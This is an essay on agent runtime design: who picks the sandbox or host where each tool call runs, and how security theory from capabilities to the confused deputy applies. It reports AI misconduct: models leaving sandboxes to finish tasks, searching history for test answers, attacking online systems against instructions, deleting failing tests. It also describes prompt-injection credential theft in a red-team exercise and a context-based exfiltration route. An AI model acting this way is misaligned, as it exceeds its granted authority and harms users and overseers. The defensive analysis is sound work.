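# Keeping the Model from Controlling the Sandbox: How Agent Runtimes Choose Where Actions Run and What They Can Reach

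## What a tool-using agent is and who decides where its actions run

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions such as editing a file, running a program, querying a database or sending a request over the network. The model only produces text. A separate, trusted program called the runtime finds the requests for action in that text and carries them out. Anthropic and OpenAI call this program the harness. Each action runs in an execution environment, which may be an ordinary process on the user's laptop, an isolated process on the same machine, or a computer in a data centre. The files, passwords and network connections available in that environment limit the damage a bad action can do.

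Either the model or the runtime chooses the environment where each action runs. The model can name an environment in its request, or the runtime can select one using rules that the model cannot alter. A well-isolated environment offers little protection if the model can send an action that needs isolation to a different environment.

### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and check that the project's tests still pass. The runtime sends the model the conversation and a list of tool definitions, each giving a tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request containing an action name and arguments. The action has not run yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the application around the model extracts the arguments from the reply, performs the operation and sends the output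 back with the next request. The model receives the tool's definition and result, but not its code. This process repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a full example from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The model requests an action named "shell" and supplies a command that prints the project's README file and the working directory to run it in. The runtime executes the command, appends the file's text to the prompt under the same identifier as the request, and queries the model again. A single user message can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

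Returning the file's text to the model creates a security risk because the text enters the same prompt as the user's instructions. If someone has hidden instructions in the text, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Operating systems have long divided work in a similar way. An ordinary program cannot write to the disk directly. It makes a system call, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks permissions and does the writing. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares tool calls to system calls and the runtime to the operating system. The comparison is weaker for the size of requests, because a tool call can carry an entire program, while a system call does one small, defined thing.

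A single agent's tool calls can also run in different places. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tools that read and edit files run inside the runtime's own process. Shell commands can run in a sandbox, an execution environment whose access to files, the network and other processes is restricted from outside. Anthropic's documentation explains that servers connecting outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose, run as separate processes on the host without such restrictions. Codex has the same split. Its sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex supplies, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Environment selection, the choice of which environment runs a call, happens separately for each call, so describing an agent as "sandboxed" tells a reader little.

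### What to do, where, and with what authority

Before a tool call can run, something must decide what action to take and with what arguments, which execution environment to run it in, and what authority to give it. Authority is the set of rights the process has once it starts: the files it can read and write, the credentials it holds, and the addresses it can contact. The choice of environment often affects authority, because each machine has its own disk, stored passwords, and position on the network. But authority can also vary within a single environment, which can run the same program with or without an access token. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, or contact through the actions and environments it has.

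Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime that separates proposing an action from executing it. The model proposes; the runtime determines whether the action runs, how, and under what constraints. They write the permission step as a function:

*D*: *T* × *A* × Σ × *P* → {allow, prompt, deny}

Here *T* is the set of tools, *A* the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the session and *P* the permission policy. "Prompt" means that the runtime refers the decision to a person. The function returns only a verdict on whether the action runs. The runtime takes the environment from the record it keeps for each tool, which can include a working directory and the component that executes shell commands.

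In the same notation, environment selection is a function *E* that maps the same four inputs to an execution environment. The model picks a tool from *T* and writes the arguments in *A*. If changing the arguments can change the output of *E*, the model has some control over where its action runs. If *E* ignores the arguments, the model still has a little indirect choice, because by calling "run_tests" instead of "deploy" it picks whichever environment the host assigned to that action. It cannot choose an environment that the host left off the list.

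### Running the tests through two interfaces

To run the project's tests through a narrow interface, the model sends the name "run_tests" with no arguments. The model chooses whether and when to make this request. The runtime then looks up what the project has defined for that name: a test command the developers wrote beforehand, a directory with a copy of the project, and an isolated environment with no network access or credentials. It runs the command there and returns the passes and failures.

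A wider interface uses the same name but takes three arguments: a working directory, a host, and a flag that turns the sandbox on or off. Each has a legitimate use, because a large project has several test directories, some tests need a particular machine, and some tests fail inside a sandbox.

The directory argument also determines which code runs, because test programs usually load their configuration and test files from the directory in which they start. If the runtime draws the sandbox's boundary around the working directory, the same argument moves that boundary. The host argument determines which files, credentials and network neighbours are present. With the flag off, the tests run with all the rights of the account that runs the runtime. A runtime that carries out such a request is what security theorists call a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of a model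 that has none.

| Decision | "run_tests" alone | "run_tests" with directory, host and sandbox flag |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | The model chooses to run the tests; the runtime holds the command and the directory | The model also chooses the directory, and so which test files and configuration load |
| Where to do it | The runtime | The model, by naming the host |
| With what authority | The runtime fixes files, credentials and network access | The model, through the flag and through whatever the chosen host can reach |

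The table assumes that the runtime accepts the model's arguments as given, but a runtime can also refuse them. The "exec" tool of the agent program OpenClaw lets the model specify a working directory, a host and an option to leave the sandbox, but OpenClaw's *Exec tool* lists conditions under which the runtime rejects the last two. Claude Code's shell tool has a flag for retrying a failed command outside the sandbox, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a setting that makes the runtime ignore that flag. Who decides where an action runs therefore depends on whether the runtime simply obeys such arguments or can refuse them under its own policy. Vendors have issued security advisories for runtimes that obeyed arguments they should have refused.

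*Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a stricter runtime design in which the host fixes remote addresses, credentials and connection methods in advance. The model can select only from registered names and cannot supply its own address.

Grida's *Execution authority*, a specification for a program that hosts agents, turns this into a rule for classifying operations by who chooses the inputs that carry authority and how completely the host's definition bounds the effects. Under this rule, a function named "fetch" can fall into any class. It is a trusted service if the host fixes the address, but it belongs with unrestricted execution if the model may supply any address. It is a bounded operation if the model supplies the address and the host checks every connection, including redirects, against permissions it granted beforehand. The two versions of "run_tests" differ in the same way.

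### When the action is "run this code"

Even the narrow "run_tests" lets an agent run arbitrary code if it can edit the project's files, because tests are code. The agent can put that code in a test and then send the harmless-looking request to run it. Grida explicitly keeps code that an agent can change in the class of unrestricted execution, even when a trusted build service or plugin loads it later. Confining only the original edit does not contain that code.

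Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies similar reasoning to a mode in which a classifier replaces most human approvals. When a user enters the mode, Claude Code drops any standing permission for blanket shell access, script interpreters such as Python, or package managers' "run" commands, since each would allow arbitrary code to run. In the test example, a fixed action name lets the runtime control the environment and the authority, but the model still decides much of what runs.

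A tool that accepts any command or program as its argument restricts almost nothing by itself, because the code can do whatever is allowed in the place where it runs. Strands Agents' *Sandbox*, the documentation for a toolkit that developers use to build agents, shows a narrow tool next to a general one. The narrow tool, "lint", takes a file path and returns a list of errors in that file, while the general tool takes any shell command. Limiting an agent to checking files with "lint" offers no protection if the agent also has the general tool, because it can do the same work, and anything else, through the shell. In the documentation's example, "lint" also inserts the path directly into a shell command, so a path containing shell syntax could do more than check a file. Both tools send their work to the same sandbox, which limits what they can do.

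Many runtimes read each command before running it and refuse the bad ones, but a command's text is a poor guide to its effects, which depend on the files and programs it loads. For general code execution, containment therefore has to rest on the environment where the code runs. Anthropic describes both kinds of control in its own product. Permission checks happen before a command runs and rely on its text and, in one mode, on a classifier's judgement. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process, so they hold even when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

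Environments differ in how they separate the code from the rest of the machine. The lightest kind restricts a process directly. For example, Anthropic offers a sandbox program that lets a developer list the directories and network hosts a process may use. A container gives a group of processes their own view of files, other processes and the network, but they still use the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine that the runtime starts for one task or session.

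None of this isolation stops data from leaving by a permitted route. Code that can read a secret and send a message to an outside server can leak the secret without escaping its execution environment. Traffic that leaves the environment is called egress, and it includes the lookups that turn a name into a network address.

### What the design has to withstand

The model may be mistaken, influenced by something it has read, or pursuing something nobody asked for. A sound design works in all three cases.

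An agent's honest mistakes usually come from misunderstanding its environment. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test copy and delete it. The security company Sophos discusses a more serious case from 2026, in which a model whose instructions ruled out internet access found real systems online and attacked them as part of its exercise.

Models have become harder to manipulate, but attacks still sometimes succeed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. Hostile text can also come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the employee's cloud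 credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have stopped the attack.

The unrequested goal can be modest. Anthropic distinguishes an overeager agent, which tries to finish the user's task and uses a credential it happened to find, from a misaligned model, which has a goal of its own. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. A model that is working around an obstacle is the hardest case for a designer because it may try one route after another, whereas a mistaken model runs into a gap by accident. Jin and colleagues treat the model as an unreliable component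 rather than a malicious party. That is a reasonable starting point for a permission system, but accidents alone don't test a boundary very thoroughly.

Limits in the environment don't require anyone to diagnose why an agent attempted a harmful action. For example, a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it. But these limits depend on other parts of the system. Jin and colleagues assume that the host application, the runtime's enforcement code and the operating system work as documented, and they exclude a compromised host from their threat model. A bug in the runtime can therefore defeat the limits. They also cannot guarantee how an outside service will behave once the runtime has sent it an authorised request.

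### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about these designs support different claims. Security theory shows which limits follow from which assumptions, but not whether any product meets those assumptions. Published designs describe what the builders intended, sometimes in little detail, and even a complete description would not show that the product works. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, complains that makers of sandbox products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

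Security advisories and disclosed cloud flaws are stronger evidence, but only that a particular system had a particular error. They give no failure rate, because nobody files reports on runtimes that did not fail. Controlled experiments do give rates, but only for the models and conditions the experimenters chose, and new models arrive within months. Many standard agent benchmarks help little here because, as Jin and colleagues point out, they score whether the agent completed the task and do not fully capture whether it stayed within its authority. Incident reports describe actual damage to deployed systems, but the company whose agent caused it often writes the report and decides how much to publish.

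## The theory of limiting what a program can reach

In the 1960s, several people's programs began to share one computer, so operating systems had to keep each program away from other people's files. An agent's runtime now has a similar job. Operating-system designers worked out most of the relevant ideas between 1965 and 1988, and a short rule for choosing an environment follows from them.

### Capabilities

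*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965; journal version 1966) describes a system in which each computation has a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Each entry points to one object, such as a block of stored data or an input/output device, and records the permitted uses, such as reading without writing. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list, so it can ask to read item 3 but has no way to name a resource that isn't on the list. If it uses a position that has no entry, or tries to write to an item it can only read, the system suspends the computation and alerts the one that created it.

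Debugging was a major reason for this design. A program under test probably contains mistakes, so the debugger would create a separate computation for it, with its own shorter list, and copy over only the entries the test needed. The debugger could pass on only rights it had itself, and it could weaken an entry when copying it, for instance by granting the right to run a piece of code but not to read it. It could also remove the entry later.

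An agent's tool list can work like this, because a tool name that the host never registered matches nothing. The comparison no longer holds when a tool accepts any file path or network address, because the model can then name anything on the machine or the internet, and the runtime has to decide separately whether to allow access.

### Checking every access

A list of rights limits nothing unless the system consults it each time. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share a computer when one of them might be hostile. The study's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

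- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The reason for the size limit is that nobody can otherwise know whether the other two hold.

Anderson tested Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check off. Even if the supervisor counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. By the same reasoning, if a runtime sandboxes shell commands but edits files from its own unsandboxed process, as Claude Code does, its file-editing code is part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny.

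Anderson thought that such a machine could still support a reasonably secure database query system if users could submit queries but not write programs. This is an early version of the distinction between a narrow tool and a shell. Even then, someone could have built a hidden way around the checks into the query software or the operating system beneath it, so the study called for highly reliable people with security clearances to build and maintain both.

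*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) draws eight design principles from experience. One of them, least privilege, requires that every program and user have only the rights needed to do the job. A test run, for example, needs a copy of the project but not the password for the production database. If the tests don't have the password, they can't misuse it when they malfunction, and investigators have fewer programs to examine if the password leaks.

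Their principle of fail-safe defaults denies access unless there is a reason to permit it. If an operator forgets to list a permitted item, someone's work stops and they complain, whereas a missing entry on a list of forbidden items can go unnoticed for years because everything keeps working. For environment selection, this means that an action with no assigned environment should not run at all, which engineers call failing closed. Sending unassigned actions to the host machine makes the most dangerous environment the default.

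Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access, and they distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the rights may have changed. Their warning also applies to agent runtimes, which often remember approvals. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while simplicity and complete checking had failed to thrive. Those two principles closely match Anderson's requirements that the mechanism be small and always in use.

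### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A system can check every access and still do the wrong thing. Hardy (1988) illustrates this in *The Confused Deputy* with a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file for its debugging output.

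Tymshare's staff later made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics went into a file in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory. The company's billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX. A customer learned its name and supplied it as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file for writing because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

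The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to BILL. But the compiler was using its own licence on behalf of a customer who had no right to write there, which makes it a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the term formally. Let *U* be a user, *D* a deputy and (*o*, *r*) a privilege, meaning a right *r* over an object *o*. *D* is a confused deputy if *U* lacks (*o*, *r*), *D* has it, *U* sends *D* a request, and *D* exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence of that request.

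Hardy explains why the obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse all file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there, or all names in SYSX, because some people might have legitimate access to that directory. Banning the name BILL would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

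With capabilities, the compiler would hold a direct reference to the statistics file and use it only for statistics. The customer would hand over a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. Customers who cannot write to BILL have no capability for writing to it that they could hand over, so the compiler never has to judge whether a name is acceptable.

The story carries over to an agent whose "run_tests" action lets the model specify a directory and a host:

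| At Tymshare | In the agent |
|---|---|
| The customer who supplies a file name | The model, which may be following text it has read |
| The compiler, with its licence for SYSX | The runtime, with the rights of the account it runs under |
| The file name | The directory or host argument |
| The operating system's call for opening files | The tool that runs the command in the place given |
| The billing file | Files and credentials on a host that the task did not need |

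Other papers treat the whole agent as the deputy. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query. Cloud services that use their own credentials for a customer's request can make the same mistake. Hardy wrote that his compiler served two masters, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies a coding agent's two masters as the person who installed it and whatever outside content it last retrieved.

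So an agent can go wrong in two places. The model can mistake a web page's instructions for the user's, and the runtime can treat the model's requests as if the host had authorised them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as especially prone to such failures because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. Better training may reduce the model's errors. The runtime's error is an ordinary software problem, and designers can fix it while assuming that the model can still be fooled.

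### A rule for selecting the environment

The general selection function *E* had the model's arguments among its inputs. The design rule leaves them out:

*e* = *s*(policy, session, action name)

Here *e* is the execution environment, including its files, credentials and network access. The policy is what the host's operator wrote in advance. The session contains facts that the runtime established itself, such as who the user is and which project they opened. The action name comes from a fixed list. Neither the model's arguments nor the text in its context is an input to *s*. A runtime follows the rule if, with the three inputs held constant, no change to the arguments or the context changes the environment.

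"Session" is the easiest input to get wrong. If one tool call changes the working directory, and the runtime uses the current working directory to choose the environment for the next call, the model's earlier argument has indirectly become an input to *s*. The same thing happens if *s* reads a settings file that the agent can edit. Every part of the session that *s* uses has to come from the user or the host, through a channel the model can't write to.

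The action still receives its arguments, and the runtime can still inspect them. Jin and colleagues define a permission function that uses a call's arguments to determine whether to allow it. This is compatible with the rule as long as the function only permits or refuses calls, because a refusal stops a call without sending it somewhere else.

Dennis and Van Horn described a similar mechanism, using the example of a routine that updated a database shared by many separate users. A caller could start the routine only at approved entry points and could pass it one of the caller's own capabilities. The system then ran the routine with that capability, a means of returning to the caller, and a list of rights that the routine's owner had attached to the entry point and that the caller could not change.

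### Four pairs or twelve

Suppose an agent has four actions: "read_docs", "edit_code", "run_tests" and "deploy". The operator has three environments: an isolated sandbox, a build machine with network access, and the production server. There are four possible pairs of action and environment if the policy assigns one environment to each action, and 4 × 3 = 12 if each action instead has an environment parameter with three possible values.

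The operator wanted four of those twelve pairs. The other eight exist only because the interface allows every action in every environment. One of them is "run_tests" on the production server, where a test that clears the database before it starts would clear the real one. Adding a fifth action creates one more pair under the fixed assignment and three more with the parameter. Adding a fourth environment instead creates four more pairs with the parameter, but none under the fixed assignment until the operator assigns something to it. If the parameter accepts any network address, the number of pairs is unlimited.

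If the tests sometimes need the build machine, the operator can register a second action, "run_tests_on_build_machine", which brings the total to five. Someone who needed all twelve pairs could register twelve names, which is the same number of pairs the parameter gives. The rule's advantage is that a person has considered each pair and written it down.

The count is not a measure of risk, because one bad pair can outweigh the rest. Let *h*(*a*, *e*) be the worst harm that action *a* can do in environment *e*, and write *s*(*a*) for the environment that the policy assigns to *a* in the current session. The model still picks the action, so the operator has to plan for the worst one on offer:

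max over *a* of *h*(*a*, *s*(*a*)) ≤ max over *a* and *e* of *h*(*a*, *e*)

The left side covers the four assigned pairs, and the right side covers all twelve. The two sides are equal when one of the assigned pairs is the worst of the twelve. For example, if "deploy" accepts any shell command and runs it on the production server, the model can do anything there that the account allows, even though the runtime follows the rule. The rule therefore has to be combined with least privilege, applied to both the list of actions and each environment.

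The worst available action can also change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a coding agent that needs a particular file for one step of a repair. A fixed list or sandbox would leave the file available for the whole run, even after that step is finished. Because *s* takes the session as an input, a policy can move an action to a more restricted environment once a step is complete. The signal that the step is complete must come from something the runtime observed, such as a passing test, and not from the model's statement that it is done.

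### How data crosses between environments

Even a careful assignment of environments can allow more than the operator intended, because the same model sees the results from all of them. Suppose environment *A* holds a company's private files and has no network connection, while environment *B* can contact the internet but holds no private files. An operator who reviews each separately will find that neither can leak the files on its own.

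The leak takes two tool calls. The model requests a private file, and the runtime reads it in *A* and returns the text to the model's context. The model then requests a web search with part of the private text in the search terms, and the runtime runs the search in *B*. The model's context carried the data from *A* to *B*, even though the runtime chose the correct environment both times, no code escaped from *A*, and the two environments never exchanged a message.

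The agent's reach is therefore larger than the union of what *A* and *B* allow separately. *A*'s list of effects includes reading private files and *B*'s includes sending messages outside, but neither includes sending private files outside, which becomes possible only when one agent can use both. The selection rule does not prevent this, because it keeps arguments from choosing the environment but still delivers them to the action that runs there. Santos-Grueiro includes such combinations of reading and network access among the attacks a coding agent faces. He also notes that withdrawing a permission does not remove the earlier context, so if the runtime closes *A* after the agent has read the file, the text is still in the conversation.

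Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem as controlling information after its release. For example, a person may show income records to a tax adviser but want to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. One system they describe, ADEPT, recorded the classification of everything that went into a file and gave the output the highest classification recorded. In 1975, they considered such mechanisms rare and incomplete.

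An agent runtime can apply ADEPT's method to a whole session. Once the model has read something private, the runtime marks the session as private and refuses every action that can send data outside. The model's behaviour affects later decisions only by removing options, so a manipulated model can't use the mark to gain access. The restriction makes agents considerably less useful. A coding agent that has read a company's source code could no longer look up public documentation, which is a large part of what people want it to do. Operators can keep both private data and network access by letting only a separate agent with its own context use the network, but the separation fails if the agents can pass each other free text.

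A model can also send data through its choice of requests. If it can choose between two fixed web requests, each choice can reveal one bit of a secret, even if neither request accepts an argument. This is too slow for copying a code base, but it might be fast enough for a short password.

### Assumptions behind the rule

All of this depends on the runtime carrying out the policy correctly. Anderson assumed that the system reliably identifies its users, that someone protects the equipment and communication lines, and that the hardware works. Santos-Grueiro, like Jin and colleagues, assumes a sound host, and also excludes sandbox escapes and tools that bypass the runtime. Testing gives limited reassurance about any of these assumptions. Anderson pointed out that a system's security is still unknown after testers fail to break into it, because the result depends on their skill.

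The policy must also be correct, and the agent must not be able to change it. Systems that issue a separate permission for each tool call also depend on a correct policy. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) acknowledges that its checks cannot compensate for a policy that permits too much. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* says that an agent that can rewrite its own policy files has already escaped control. Saltzer and Schroeder showed that to find out whether someone can read a file, a reviewer must check that person's current rights, whether they can change those rights, whether they can change who is able to change them, and so on. For a coding agent, this review should include configuration files in the project directory, which the agent can usually edit.

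Long tasks raise a problem that Hardy's compiler did not have. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) argues that capabilities solve the confused-deputy problem for a single request, but that a program working through many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once and use the wrong one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the rights shared by everyone in the chain of delegation. If the user can read databases 1 and 2 and the agent can read databases 2 and 3, the agent can read only database 2 on that user's behalf. This would stop the salary query, but it would not prevent a malicious web page from steering the agent into misusing database 2, because the user and the agent are both allowed to read it.

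No rule about environments or rights can catch misuse of access that the task requires. A customer using Hardy's repaired compiler could still give it a capability for the wrong one of their files and lose that file's contents. An agent with permission to edit a project can delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, even when each of its tool calls runs in the correct environment with the correct rights. The operator can make such damage easier to undo by giving the agent a copy of the project and having a person review the changes before they reach the original.

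## Published designs: the runtime chooses the execution environment

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described agent systems that keep the runtime outside the sandbox. In both, the developer who starts a session chooses its environment before the model produces any output. Anthropic adopted this design after running a simpler one that proved hard to repair.

### Anthropic's single container and its replacement

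Anthropic runs agents for other companies through a service called Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the first version, in which one container held the runtime, the sandbox where the model's code ran, and the session (the log of everything that had happened so far). This was easy to build because the runtime could edit files with ordinary system calls and the engineers had no interfaces between services to design.

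If the container failed, though, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, the engineers could see only its event stream, where a bug in the runtime, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find the cause they had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held users' data, so in practice they couldn't debug it. The runtime was also designed for everything the model worked on to be in the same container, so customers who wanted an agent to work inside their private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the runtime themselves. Code the model wrote also ran in the same container as credentials.

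The replacement separates the session log, the runtime and the sandbox. The runtime now calls a sandbox in the same way as any other tool:

execute(name, input) → string

It sends a name and an input and gets text back, regardless of what kind of machine runs the action. A second interface, provision({resources}), creates a sandbox from a standard recipe. If a container dies during a task, the runtime reports the failure to the model as a tool error. If the model tries again, the runtime can build a new container from the recipe. The model's retry can affect when a container starts, but the recipe determines what is in it. Because the log is stored separately, a new copy of the runtime can replace a crashed one and continue from the last recorded event.

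The change made sessions start faster. In the old design, every session had to set up its container and copy the project's code before the model could begin, even if it never ran a command. Anthropic reports that the time to first token, the wait between accepting work and producing the first piece of a response, fell by roughly 60% in the median case. At the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, it fell by more than 90%. These figures come from the company's own tests. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) repeats them as results "in our testing", but neither article gives the waiting times in seconds, the number of sessions or the mix of tasks, which matters because sessions that never need a container save the most. The figures measure only the wait for the first output, so they don't show how much sooner an agent finishes a job.

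Anthropic calls the model and runtime together the "brain" and the sandboxes and tools the "hands", so its statement that the brain provisions containers leaves open whether the model or the runtime decides. The service's settings are clearer because a customer defines an agent (a model, a prompt and tools) separately from an environment, and each session pairs the two. The customer creates an environment once and passes its ID when starting a session, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. Each session gets a fresh Linux container and shares no files with other sessions, even those using the same environment.

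Anthropic does not keep versions of environments, so if a customer edits one, later sessions with the same ID get the edited configuration. The environment also doesn't cover Anthropic's web search and web page retrieval tools, which run on Anthropic's servers, so choosing a self-hosted environment does not limit them.

### Where OpenAI's Agents SDK puts the choice

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced built-in sandbox support for the Agents SDK, a library developers use to build agents and run them in their own applications. OpenAI's reasons were much the same as Anthropic's. The design keeps credentials away from generated code, lets an agent survive the loss of a container, and starts sandboxes only when an agent needs them.

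OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* guide describes the sandbox provider as "part of the run configuration, not the agent definition". The agent definition holds the model, instructions, tools and default starting files. The developer names the provider in a separate setting when starting a run. By changing only that setting, the developer can run the same agent on a laptop during development and in a hosted container later. The model can't change the setting through a tool call because it is in the developer's code and not in any tool.

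A developer can follow the rule that the runtime chooses the environment and still choose a weak one. OpenAI recommends starting with a client called Unix-local, which is quick to set up. It also notes that this client runs in a workspace on the host machine, and that Docker and hosted providers isolate the agent more strongly. If a developer forgets to switch before release, model-written code will run on the application's own machine.

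A list called the manifest describes what a new sandbox contains at the start: files, code repositories, outside storage, environment variables and user accounts. It has rules for both ends of a copy:

- The destination must be a path relative to the workspace. "repo/task.md" is acceptable, but an absolute path is not, and neither is a path that uses ".." to climb out of the workspace.
- A file copied from the developer's machine must come from inside a base directory, which by default is the one where the developer's program is running.
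- To use local files from elsewhere, the developer has to grant access to a specific absolute path. OpenAI advises making such grants as small as possible and preferring read-only access for shared inputs.

OpenAI uses the first rule because relative paths work with every provider. The rule also prevents a manifest entry from placing a file outside the workspace. But these rules apply only to the manifest. A shell command can still open any path that the sandbox and the operating system allow, so the provider's isolation has to limit what commands can reach.

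When a run begins, the runtime finds its sandbox in a fixed order:

1. If the developer passes in a live sandbox session, the runtime uses it.
2. Otherwise, if the run is resuming from the runtime's own saved state, the runtime resumes the sandbox session recorded there.
3. Otherwise, if the developer passes in sandbox state saved separately, the runtime resumes from that.
4. Otherwise, the runtime creates a new sandbox. It uses the manifest supplied for this run or, if there is none, the agent's default manifest.

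The model's arguments don't affect any of these steps. The manifest matters only in step 4, so if a developer removes a folder of private documents from it and then resumes yesterday's session, the folder is still in that sandbox, along with anything the agent wrote there. On a live session, the runtime can add some files, but it can't remove existing entries or change the root directory, environment variables, users, groups or storage connections. To remove access reliably, the developer has to start a new sandbox.

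### One environment per agent in Strands

Strands Agents has a simpler design, in which the agent's process stays on the developer's host and the developer gives the agent one sandbox when creating it. The sandbox only accepts requests to run commands or code and to read, write, delete or list files. Every tool that uses the sandbox sends its commands and file operations to the same place, so the model has no environments to choose between.

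The method for running commands accepts an optional working directory and environment variables. A tool's developer can set these or let the model set them. The standard shell tool starts a fresh shell for every call, so a directory change in one command does not carry over to the next. This removes one indirect way for an earlier argument to affect a later choice of environment. Files do persist, so an agent can still change what a later command does by editing a file that the command loads.

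Strands lets the developer decide how strict the restrictions are, and the developer can turn the sandbox off and run commands on the host. One example in the documentation replaces the standard shell tool with a "stricter variant" for read-only commands. The new tool uses the same sandbox, and its description includes an instruction not to modify files. A model that ignores this instruction can still modify anything the sandbox lets it write. To enforce read-only access, the developer has to restrict the sandbox's file permissions.

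### Environments that the customer supplies

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to host the agent's runtime while the customer supplies the machine that carries out the agent's actions. In Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the environment is a queue of work. The customer runs a program called a worker, which takes a session from the queue, runs each tool call locally and posts the result back. If no worker is connected, the session waits until one claims it.

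In OpenAI's equivalent, the Agents API, the customer's application sets the environment type to none, OpenAI-hosted or self-hosted, as OpenAI's *Architecture* describes. Choosing "none" removes the built-in shell and file-editing tools, which suits an agent that only answers questions or calls outside services. For a self-hosted session, OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* shows the application also setting the workspace directory. A program on the customer's machine then connects to OpenAI to receive commands, so the customer doesn't have to accept incoming connections. Each session has its own environment ID and needs its own copy of that program.

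Someone still has to isolate the machine. OpenAI allows it to be an ordinary laptop and warns that agents sharing an environment can access the same files and credentials. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for hardening the sandbox, restricting its network access and separating untrusted workloads. Tools run with the worker process's permissions. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox image and could not detect a compromised one. Red Hat, which offers a product for this purpose, likewise argues that self-hosting determines where code runs but not how to protect it.

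Customers can choose the execution environment below the level of the agent. Cloudflare lets an operator select either a microVM or an isolate (a lighter compartment for running code) for each agent. E2B's *OpenAI Agents API* describes one arrangement in which a controller creates a dedicated sandbox for every session. The model does not have to take part in either decision.

Self-hosting also keeps less data in-house than Anthropic's marketing suggests. *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that sensitive files and data stay within the customer's perimeter, but according to the technical documentation, tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic because the model can't choose its next action without them. If an agent reads a confidential file on the customer's machine, the file stays there, but the text that the tool returns is sent to Anthropic.

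### When the model picks from a list

When an agent has several environments, something has to choose where each action runs. Anthropic writes that a model connected to several environments "must reason about many execution environments and decide where to send work", which at first appears to give that choice back to the model. Anthropic began with a single container partly because earlier models weren't capable of this reasoning.

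Whether the selection rule permits the model's choice of environment depends on how the model expresses it. In Managed Agents, each hand is a named tool. If the operator ties each name to one environment, the model chooses only an action name, which the rule permits. The Agents SDK similarly lets an outer agent call other agents as tools. The developer gives each inner agent its own sandbox provider and manifest, so a call to a "test_runner" agent runs in the environment the developer assigned to that name.

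Codex has tried a more open design, in which a tool call can name the environment it runs in. *Codex CLI Multi-Environment Sessions* (2026), a blog post based largely on proposed code changes, describes the feature, which was still in alpha on 5 May 2026. The runtime looks up the call's `environment_id` field in a registry, where each entry has its own working directory, sandbox settings and permissions. Before a turn begins, the application can supply a list of environments for it, keep the conversation's existing list, or pass an empty list to remove all access. An unknown ID in the application's list stops the turn before it starts.

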